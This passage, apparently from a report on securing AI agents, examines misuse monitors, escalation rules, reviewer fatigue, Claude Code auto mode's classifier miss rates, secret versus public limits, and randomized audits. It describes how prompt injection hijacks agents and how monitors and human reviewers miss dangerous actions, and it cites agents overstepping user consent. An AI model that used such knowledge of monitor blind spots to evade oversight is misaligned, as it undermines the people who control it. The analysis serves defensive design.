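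A company that runs its own model can also detect misuse from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier trained on these numbers. The classifier carries information forward from one token to the next, so it doesn't have to reread the text. When limited to flagging at most 5% of harmless records, it caught 93.1% of harmful segments of agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text under the same limit. With 64 users at once and an extra processor for the classifier, the main model's output slowed by only 0.6%. The shop couldn't use this method with a model it rents from a vendor, because it couldn't access the activations.

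The methods also need different amounts of stored data. A cumulative sum needs one number for each customer, and a list of components needs a row of yes-or-no entries. Keeping a user's most suspicious requests means storing the full text, which might include medical questions, business plans or passwords pasted in by mistake. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Storing only a number reveals less if someone steals the records, but it leaves customers little evidence for disputing a decision and staff little to check.

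Errors also last longer with a running total than with a fixed cutoff. If a fixed cutoff wrongly blocks a message, the customer can rephrase it and carry on, but a false alarm added to a running total makes the next one more likely. Old evidence therefore has to expire, but an attacker can wait for that to happen, just as someone guessing passwords can wait for a lockout to end. The shop's allowance of $10 a month is one way to set how quickly evidence expires.

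Other people can also attack a record that follows a customer. If the shop counted every message sent under a customer's email address, a stranger could submit suspicious complaints in that customer's name until the host stopped issuing refunds. Text planted on a courier's page could have the same effect if the classifier added the text's score to the record of the customer who had asked about the parcel. The shop can prevent most of this by counting only what a customer writes while logged in and by keeping a separate score for each outside site the agent reads.

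## Rules for handing decisions to a person

The host can respond to a high score by asking a person to decide instead of blocking the action. In the shop example, it does this when the cumulative sum for a customer's refunds passes the alarm level. An escalation rule determines when the host asks. If it asks too rarely, harmful actions go through without review, but if it asks too often, the reviewer tires and starts approving harmful actions along with the rest.

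### When a host asks

The shop's $100 rule uses the payment amount to determine which decisions go to a person. It is easy to apply but doesn't catch small payments that are wrong, such as those for the repeated $90 claims.

Other rules depend on the type of action. For example, Claude Code users can write an ask rule that requires approval for every upload to a shared code repository. Claude Code applies these rules before its classifier, so the prompt appears even if the classifier would have allowed the upload. But the rules match how a command begins, and the same upload written another way may not trigger the prompt. For users who need a firmer boundary, Anthropic suggests a hook that inspects the whole command.

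A host can also ask a person when its classifier is unsure. The shop could let through messages that score below 0.4, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to staff. This works only if the classifier's mistakes fall mostly between those two scores, because staff never see an attack that scores 0.1. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model score the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Catching every dangerous action required a cutoff that also sent almost every safe one to a person.

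The last common rule is to hand the decision to a person after several blocked attempts. One block may be a mistake, but repeated blocks suggest that the agent is stuck or that someone has hijacked it.

### A reviewer's attention as a budget

Suppose the shop pays 10,000 refunds a month, 500 of them over $100, and a proper review takes three minutes. Staff then spend 25 hours a month on reviews. If the shop lowers the limit to $50 and 2,000 refunds exceed it, proper reviews would take 100 hours. With only 40 hours available, staff would have 72 seconds for each refund, and the large ones would get less scrutiny than before.

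An attacker can also use up staff's review time. Someone who files 1,500 false claims for $101 each adds 75 hours of work, so honest customers wait longer or staff spend less time on each claim. The shop can limit how many claims each customer has waiting for review and put the largest claims first. It should also leave each claim unpaid until somebody has looked at it, because otherwise an attacker could get false claims paid by flooding the queue.

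Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. At the fiftieth review, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only 64% of all actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though the host allowed some of them without review.

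Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the host escalated 88% of routine actions, and never when the host escalated 26%. With more than about 100 harmless actions, the 26% policy also began to fail.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so a company can't use the numbers to decide how often to ask a reviewer. But the simulation shows that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, asking them about every decision is less safe than asking about a well-chosen subset.

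Reviewers may also disagree about what to stop. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, each time playing a role with a different attitude to risk. It called 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious one. Human reviewers might agree more, but a company that hasn't told its staff what counts as too risky will probably get different decisions from different people.

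### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic built auto mode to reduce the number of prompts, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, gives the order in which it decides:

1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules settle any action they match, with a few exceptions. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.
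2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.
4. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage is fast and outputs only a yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second is slower and rereads the same material, reasoning about it before deciding. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results of the agent's tools, so instructions planted on a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

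| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow stage can cancel a block but never add one. It would cut the number of blocks per 1,000 harmless actions from 85 to 4, but more dangerous actions would get through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

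With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The rate also depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the exact target or the risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they chose ambiguous requests on purpose.

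Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's project. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with permission checks turned off, so that result is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

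The classifier misses some harmful commands because a command to build a program, for example, looks the same whether the build script deletes temporary files or the user's source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested approval systems on 102 tasks that hid damage inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with a system that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judged what had changed, the figure fell to 6.9%. Both the agent and the classifier used other companies' models, so Anthropic's own might do better. The isolated copy can't undo effects outside it, such as a sent message, so the team turned off its network access. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

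### Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change either number. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

Honest users would rarely reach these limits if false blocks were independent. In a session of 1,000 harmless actions with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a user would average 4 false blocks. The chance of three blocks in a row somewhere in the session is about 6 in 100,000 (998 possible starting points, each with a chance of 0.004³). The chance of reaching twenty in total is about 1 in 100 million. With the fast stage alone, about 43% of these sessions would be paused for three blocks in a row, and nearly all would reach twenty in total.

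In very long sessions, false blocks can add up to a pause, because the count toward the limit of twenty resets only when it triggers a pause. After 5,000 harmless actions, the expected number of false blocks is 20, and slightly more than half of such sessions would have paused at least once.

False blocks are probably not independent, though, because the actions in a session share a user, a project and a goal, and the agent often tries something similar after a block. Anthropic says that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. For instance, if nobody has listed a company's own storage service as trusted, the classifier may treat every upload to it as a leak.

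Suppose the average stays at 4 false blocks per 1,000 actions, but each false block gives the next action a 50% chance of being blocked too. The blocks then come in about two clusters per session, and a quarter of the clusters reach three blocks, so the chance of a pause rises from 6 in 100,000 to about 39%. The chance could also be high for ambiguous work. At the 31.9% false block rate that Ji and colleagues measured, ten harmless actions would have an 18% chance of three false blocks in a row, even without clustering.

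The limits exist because a hijacked agent can also keep trying. If the classifier independently missed 17% of dangerous actions, the agent would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through in three attempts, and a 98% chance in twenty. A host that paused after five blocks in a row instead of three would interrupt only 12% of the clustered honest sessions, but a hijacked agent would have a 61% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The real chances are probably lower, since similar attempts may well fail for the same reason, but a higher limit still increases availability at the expense of safety.

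An outsider could also trigger the pause on purpose by planting text that leads the agent to attempt actions the classifier will block. If the user is away, the task stays unfinished until they return and answer the prompt.

Claude Code originally ended the run at either limit if no user was present. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working, unless the developer has connected another way to ask for approval. An unattended task can now continue after a series of false blocks, but the two limits no longer stop a hijacked agent from trying again. A company that runs agents overnight needs its own limit, such as a spending cap or a program that ends the run after a set number of blocks.

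Companies that adopt auto mode can't judge it by how often it blocks something. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode's classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a block. To judge the classifier, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocks were correct.

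### How well people review

When an agent pauses, the decision goes back to a person who may not look closely. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported a few months earlier. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

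To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

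The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding a tired person behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents run for longer without interruption, so the study deserves some caution. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code or customers of their own to lose, and people may read more carefully when their own work is at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect who was still answering prompts by then, since people who click quickly answer more of them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier, since it did badly on ambiguous ones.

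These objections would have to account for a very large gap. Even if developers caught three times as many commands in their own projects, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier did. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't keep them safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and wants independent verification of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

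In Anthropic's data from real use, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because an AI model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may be more likely to choose manual approval, so the tasks may have differed.

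Research from outside the company supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, but they also commented less as their workload grew, which fits habituation at least as well.

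*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of an agent's code still often approved some of its actions without a close look. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Giving developers more training may therefore do little to fix approval fatigue.

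The prompts themselves are often inadequate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide sensibly, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A person would probably decide better with a short list of the files about to be lost, like the reports that Wu, Chen and colleagues gave their automatic approver.

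### Repeated login prompts and number matching

An attacker who can trigger approval requests can cause fatigue instead of waiting for it to develop. In September 2022, someone broke into Uber's internal systems using a contractor's password, which they had probably bought. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into other employees' accounts, downloaded internal messages and took information from an invoice management tool. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or the systems that run its apps. It locked its code against changes, replaced access keys and made employees log in again.

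Dark Reading's *Microsoft Authenticator to Enforce Number Matching* reports that Microsoft counted 382,000 MFA fatigue attacks in one year. Weinert (2022) says in the Microsoft blog post *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every later request also had a 1% chance, an attacker who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. The actual chance may differ, because repeated requests may make people more suspicious or more desperate to stop them. A cap on requests would help, but an attacker could deliberately reach it to keep the owner from logging in, as with an account lockout.

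Number matching works better because the user has to type a number from the login screen into the phone to approve the request. When an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user can't approve it by accident or out of annoyance. Sending more requests doesn't help the attacker, because each has a new number. Microsoft turned this on for all approval requests in its Authenticator app from May 8, 2023, according to *How number matching works in multifactor authentication push notifications for Authenticator*. Honest users have to type a few digits each time they log in.

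CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) calls number matching an interim measure, weaker than login methods that resist phishing. An attacker might still phone the account owner and read out the number to enter. CISA also advises companies to investigate login requests that users refuse, because a request appears only after someone has entered the right password. Requests that an agent's users refuse deserve the same attention, since a strange request may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

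Number matching does not transfer directly to agents. It separates the owner's login from a stranger's, but an agent's request comes from a session that the right user started, even if a web page has since hijacked it. Matching a number would slow the user down without showing whether the action was sensible. The shop could instead have staff enter the price from the order record before they approve a refund, and the host could reject any refund above that price. Opening the order takes longer than a click, so this check suits the 500 large refunds better than all 10,000.

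### Decisions that merit a person

People seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code can write a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are far less frequent, are written in ordinary language, and are easy to change because the work hasn't started. Users probably reject many of them over taste or misunderstandings, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

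Having a person review the plan still suits the problems developers worry about most. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of respondents had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or went the wrong way, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because of a risky command. A person who knows what they wanted can spot a misunderstanding in a plan more easily than a classifier can. But approving a plan can switch the agent to auto mode, and material it reads afterwards may lead it away from what the user approved. The host should ask again if the agent wants to do something the plan didn't include.

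A person should also decide on actions that can't be undone, provided there are few of them. In the same survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck reports that one engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode for such work and checks each tool call by hand. Engineers at two other companies keep control of messages to colleagues, which can embarrass the sender even when they do no technical harm.

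Actions that are easy to undo rarely need a person's approval. If the host keeps a copy of a project's files, a person can review an hour of edits together and restore the old version if necessary. The shop could likewise let the agent issue store credit without review, as long as staff can cancel it before the customer spends it. A bank transfer would still need approval, because the shop may never get the money back.

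## When keeping a limit secret helps

An operator can also make a limit harder to plan around by keeping it secret. For instance, the shop could leave the $100 figure out of its refund terms and never explain why some refunds take longer than others. This takes almost no effort and works against some attackers for a while, but it can hurt honest customers and sometimes the shop itself.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

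In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the rule that a system for encoding messages should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The key is secret data, usually a string of numbers or letters, that the system uses to encode and decode messages. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

The rule makes sense because many people work with a design, and it is harder to replace than a key. Designers may still keep it private, as long as the system would be secure if the design got out.

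An operator can usually change a limit without rebuilding the software, as with a cryptographic key, but a limit is much easier to guess. If the shop's refund limit is a multiple of $10 and no higher than $500, there are only 50 possibilities, compared with about 5 × 10³³ for the weakest cryptographic key that NIST accepts. The speed of each refund also shows whether the limit is higher or lower than the amount requested, whereas a wrong key reveals almost nothing about the right one.

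Replacing a limit also helps less than replacing a key. A new key is unrelated to the old one, but the shop's next limit will probably be close to $100 because its staff and customers haven't changed. Some limits are also slow to replace, such as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, which has been in place since 1970. An operator should therefore treat a limit as part of the design and assume attackers will learn it.

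### What a secret limit gains

Secrecy still makes a first attempt less profitable. Suppose a dishonest customer thinks the shop's limit is equally likely to be $50, $100, $150 or $200, and staff reject every false claim they review. A $50 claim always gets through, a $100 claim gets through three times in four, a $150 claim half the time and a $200 claim one time in four. The customer can collect at most $75 on average, by claiming $100 or $150. If the shop published its limit, the customer could claim exactly that amount and collect $125 on average, so secrecy cuts the expected loss by 40%.

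Most of this advantage disappears after the first success, because a customer whose $100 claim got through can claim $100 again.

Failed guesses may be more useful to the shop, because when a $150 claim goes to review, an employee sees a name, an address and an order number connected with a false claim. If the limit were public, a dishonest customer could stay within it and avoid review. But these details help only if somebody looks for them, and the shop would have to compare claims across customers to catch a person who makes each guess under a different name.

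### Audit scores and alert rules

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a score called DIF to choose which tax returns to audit. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) explains that the IRS keeps both the formula and the scores secret. The usual argument for secrecy is that if people knew which returns the IRS examined most closely, those who file other kinds of returns could cheat with less risk. Judges have also accepted that people who knew their own scores might find ways to lower them.

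Under the U.S. Code (2021), no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns for audit if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had upheld an order to release certain tapes because the government had not shown a serious risk that people could use them to identify taxpayers. According to the court, Congress added the rule while the Supreme Court had that order on hold. Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) reproduces an IRS email that also applies the rule to an individual DIF score.

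The Treasury Secretary oversees the IRS, so the department that benefits from the secrecy also decides whether it is necessary.

Credit card companies hide their fraud detection methods and, according to Cofone and Strandburg, often change them so that criminals can't adapt. Changing the rules makes them more like keys, since what a thief learns one month may be out of date the next. A company that never changes its rules benefits much less from hiding them.

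Banks combine public and private limits in their checks for money laundering. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, lists the public limits. A bank must report cash transactions over $10,000. It must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions that total $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect, for example, money laundering. But each bank chooses its own rules for alerting staff to transactions that deserve a closer look, and generally doesn't tell customers what they are.

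The manual gives examples of such rules. One flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another flags smaller ones, such as $3,000 each, that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. A criminal can read these examples but can't be sure which rules a particular bank uses.

An alert set below a public threshold can catch people who plan around it. The shop could publish its $100 limit and privately flag customers who make several claims between $80 and $100. A flag would only be a reason to look, because an honest customer may have a claim for a $90 coat. Similarly, the Federal Reserve told banks in October 2025 that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report.

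US banks must also hide the existence of a suspicious activity report from the customer it concerns, which made some of them unsure what they could tell customers about a blocked payment. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC addressed this in September 2026 in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction, ask where the money came from, and tell the customer that suspected fraud may be the reason for a restriction. The agencies accept that a customer might work out from these facts that the bank filed a report.

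The shop can likewise tell a customer that a refund is on hold because the claim doesn't match the order record, without revealing the classifier's score or cutoff.

### What secrecy costs

Limits leak easily because many people and programs handle them. The 50-subcommand cap in Claude Code became public with the rest of the source code. An error message may include the limit that a request exceeded. An employee who answers calls about late refunds will eventually tell somebody why they are late. If the shop writes a limit into its agent's instructions, the agent may repeat it to a customer who asks.

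Honest users can't plan around a limit they don't know. A programmer who doesn't know an agent's token budget can't split a long job into parts that fit, and may lose the whole job when the budget runs out. A customer who doesn't know that large refunds need a review may file the same claim three times, which lengthens the queue for everyone.

Outsiders also can't find mistakes in a secret rule. For example, a bank's filter for split deposits may react only when someone deposits more than $10,000 in a day, so it misses the deposits just below $10,000 that it should catch. To catch such mistakes, FFIEC has banks document their thresholds, test them regularly and have someone independent validate the monitoring. Banks also restrict access to the monitoring, and senior staff generally have to approve changes. Regulators can then examine the rules without the bank publishing them, but customers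 have to trust that the reviewers do their job.

### When hiding a rule causes more errors

Hiding a rule can make its owner's decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a lender that approves or refuses loans. Applicants can change some of the facts the lender considers, such as how much of their available credit they use, but each change has a cost. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and refusal −1, so an applicant will make any change that leads to approval and costs less than 2.

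If the rule is public, the lender can allow for this behaviour. Suppose people with a credit score of at least 50 repay their loans and others don't, and everyone is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points to get a loan. The lender can then avoid mistakes by setting the bar at 60, because people who start between 50 and 60 will raise their scores to 60, while those who start below 50 won't.

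If the lender hides the bar, applicants have to estimate it from other people's results. Suppose the bar is 60 but they guess 58. Someone who starts at 52 raises their score to 58, stops there and gets refused. Someone who starts at 59 does nothing and also gets refused. This two-point error makes the lender turn away everyone who starts between 50 and 60, all of whom would have repaid. If applicants guess 62 instead, the lender loses only those who start between 50 and 52, who think the bar is out of reach.

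Ghalme and colleagues call the difference in the lender's error rate the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a public rule

A positive price means that secrecy hurts the lender. Let e be the error rate with a public rule, and F the share of applicants whose result changes because they misjudge the secret one. All of these applicants would have got a loan under the public rule, and the secret rule refuses them. Some of the refusals are correct, because the public rule would have approved people who don't repay. But each of those approvals is one of the public rule's errors, so their share is at most e. The other refusals, a share of at least F − e, are new mistakes. The price of opacity is therefore at least (F − e) − e, or F − 2e, and secrecy must hurt the lender when

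F > 2e

For example, suppose a lender using a public rule makes 50 mistakes among 1,000 applicants, and keeping the rule secret changes the result for 120 of them. At most 50 of those changes can correct a mistake, so at least 70 are new mistakes, and the total rises by at least 20. If secrecy changed only 60 results, the total could rise or fall, depending on which applicants were affected.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform. Each simulated applicant learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than a real person could collect from friends. Applicants who knew few other borrowers were the most likely to be denied a loan they deserved.

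The experiment counted a decision as correct if it matched the platform's own risk grade, so it doesn't show how many borrowers would have repaid. The lender also took a rule designed for applicants who knew it and hid it without adjusting it. A lender that could predict what applicants would believe could choose a better secret rule. Secrecy did reduce errors in one of the team's simulated populations.

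The result matters most for limits that honest people adjust to. If the shop's agent rejects complaints over 4,000 characters, most customers would gladly shorten theirs if they knew, so hiding the limit only causes more rejections. The result matters less for an attack classifier, because few honest customers reword their messages to get past it. The people who misjudge its cutoff are mostly attackers, whom the shop wants to block.

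### When disclosure helps people cheat

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg argue that organizations exaggerate the danger of disclosing their rules. They define gaming as getting a better decision without becoming better qualified for it. Someone who learns how credit scores work and starts paying bills on time isn't gaming the score, because they have become a safer borrower.

Disclosing a rule leads to harmful gaming only if the rule depends on something loosely connected to what the organization cares about, and people can change that thing easily enough for it to be worthwhile. For instance, an employer might prefer tall applicants for a job stocking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't get taller, but can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily.

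Even when people can change their behaviour, they may not benefit from doing so. If police look for drug smugglers among passengers who buy last-minute tickets with cash, a smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card. But the card leaves a record, and the smuggler may not know the travel date that early.

Rules that combine many features are harder to game, since people need to know how the features combine and may have to change several at once. Cofone and Strandburg therefore suggest that organizations can often reveal which features they use without revealing the weight of each. They note that Canadian banks disclose how they assess mortgage risk and see no sign of gaming, because applicants can't easily change their income, employment or savings.

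Fixed limits on agents are much easier to game. The $100 rule depends on one number, which the customer chooses and can change freely. The shop can't reveal the feature and hide the weights, because there are no weights. Cofone and Strandburg also expect people to falsify data only rarely, since organizations can get much of it from third parties. Third-party data offers little protection to an agent that reads web pages, because the third party may be the attacker.

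Their advice on fixing weak rules applies better. An organization can reduce gaming, and its need for secrecy, by basing its decisions on something harder to fake. For example, the shop can take the price from the order record and add up each customer's refunds. Cofone and Strandburg warn that organizations may prefer secrecy because it saves them this work and hides how weak the rule is. When a company says it can't disclose a limit for security reasons, customers and regulators should ask what it has done to make the limit work without secrecy.

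### What AI companies publish

AI companies usually publish limits that customers have to plan around. They list API request quotas because developers need to know how many users an application can serve. Anthropic also publishes the two counts of blocked actions at which auto mode pauses, and explains what happens when an agent runs out of steps or money. In OpenAI's guide to building agents, developers choose how many failures should trigger a handoff to a person.

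Knowing a quota helps someone work out how many accounts to open, but each account still can't exceed it. The limit of twenty blocks per session also works about as well when it is public, since a hijacked agent that never gets three blocks in a row can still reach twenty.

Companies reveal less about classifier cutoffs. A refusal from one of Anthropic's classifiers comes with a policy category but no score. Anthropic has published its target refusal rate for one classifier, 0.1% of ordinary chats. Customers can learn from this target how often to expect a false alarm, without attackers learning how suspicious a message can be before the classifier blocks it.

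A false positive rate doesn't measure how many attacks get through, and a company has an incentive to publish flattering numbers. Outside testers can help. Apollo Research's tests of auto mode produced a miss rate that developers can use even though they can't examine the classifier.

Hiding a safeguard can also mislead honest users. While Anthropic was silently passing some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, a researcher could have mistaken that model's errors for Fable's. Disclosing the switch makes it easier for attackers to tell that they have triggered the safeguard, but it also lets other users know which model answered.

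### Deciding which limits to hide

An operator can decide this for each limit by asking whether it still works once attackers know it, how quickly the operator can change it, and who suffers from not knowing it. For the shop, the answers might be:

| Limit | Does it work once attackers know it? | How quickly can the shop change it? | Who suffers from not knowing it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
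| 20 tool calls per task | Yes, the host still stops the task | Immediately | Staff who give the agent long tasks | Tell staff |
| $5 model budget per task | Yes, a task still costs about $5 at most | Immediately | The same staff | Tell staff |
| Review of refunds over $100 | Only for single large claims | After updating the refund terms | Customers waiting for large refunds | Publish it and add a running total |
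| Running total of refunds | Yes, it allows $220 a year per customer without review | After updating the refund terms | Customers with several honest returns | Publish it |
| Classifier cutoff of 0.8 | Poorly, because senders can reword messages | Within a day, after testing on past messages | Customers whose messages it blocks | Hide the cutoff but give a reason for each block |

Only the classifier cutoff is worth much effort to hide. The shop should still have testers who know the cutoff try to get past the classifier, to find out how many attacks it would miss if the cutoff leaked. If the losses would be unacceptable, the shop needs another protection behind the classifier, such as a limit on what the agent can pay out or random checks of messages that pass.

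When the classifier blocks a customer's message, the customer needs to know that something went wrong and how to reach a staff member who can fix it, but doesn't need to know the score.

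## Randomized and adaptive limits

An operator can also publish a rule that applies at random. If the shop announces that staff check 5% of small refunds, a dishonest customer knows the rate but not which claims staff will pick. Another option is an adaptive limit, which changes with recent activity, such as an alert when refunds rise well above last week's average. Random checks do little when an attacker loses nothing by failing, and attackers can shift an adaptive limit if they produce some of the activity it is based on.

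### Why chance can beat a fixed plan

Suppose the shop pays some refunds by bank transfer and others as store credit, and its one reviewer has time to check only one kind each day. A fraudster files one false claim a day, worth $300 as a transfer or $100 as credit, and gets nothing if the reviewer checks that kind. The table shows what the shop loses in each case.

| | False claim for a transfer | False claim for store credit |
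|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks transfers | $0 | $100 |
| Reviewer checks store credit | $300 | $0 |

If the reviewer always checks transfers, the fraudster claims store credit and the shop loses $100 a day. Alternating between checking transfers and checking store credit is worse, because a fraudster who has worked out the pattern collects $300 one day and $100 the next, an average of $200 a day.

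Now let the reviewer check transfers with probability p, chosen afresh each morning. A false transfer claim earns 300(1 − p) on average and a false credit claim earns 100p. The fraudster picks whichever is larger, so the shop does best when they are equal:

300(1 − p) = 100p, so p = 0.75

Either claim then earns the fraudster $75, a quarter less than under the best fixed plan. Knowing the 75% doesn't help, because the fraudster must file the claim before anyone knows what the reviewer will check that day.

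The odds have to reflect what is at stake. If the reviewer tossed a coin, the fraudster would always claim transfers and make $150 a day, so a badly weighted random plan can be worse than a fixed one.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower sees it and picks the best reply. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, gives an example in which committing openly helps the leader. The leader earns 2 if both sides choose at the same time, but 3.5 by committing to play each of two actions with equal probability, because this changes the follower's best reply. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) cautions that the model doesn't fit every case, since some attackers never watch the defender first.

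### Police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport never had enough officers to cover every road in. They used to set up one checkpoint for the whole day, moving it from road to road in a fixed, repeating order. Anyone who watched for long enough could predict which roads would be clear.

In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that treats the choice of roads as a Stackelberg game. It uses estimates of how much damage an attack by each road could do, how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker in that road's traffic, and what kinds of attacker to expect. It calculates the best probability for each combination of checkpoints, then draws a schedule at random using those probabilities. Pita and colleagues describe a case with two checkpoints and three roads, one of which matters much less than the others. ARMOR might choose the two important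 roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Each important road would then have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the minor road 30% of the time.

Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint when they have information that ARMOR lacks, but the program warns them if their changes go strongly against the calculated odds. People tend to fall into patterns even when they try to be random, so frequent changes could bring back the predictability that ARMOR was meant to remove.

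The strongest evidence that ARMOR works comes from its game model, in which three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the terminals better than six teams assigned with equal odds. That comparison relies on the same estimates of damage and attacker behaviour that ARMOR uses to make its schedules. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) found that the schedules barely changed when they made successful attacks four times as damaging in the model, but they warn that such models can be quite sensitive to errors in the estimates.

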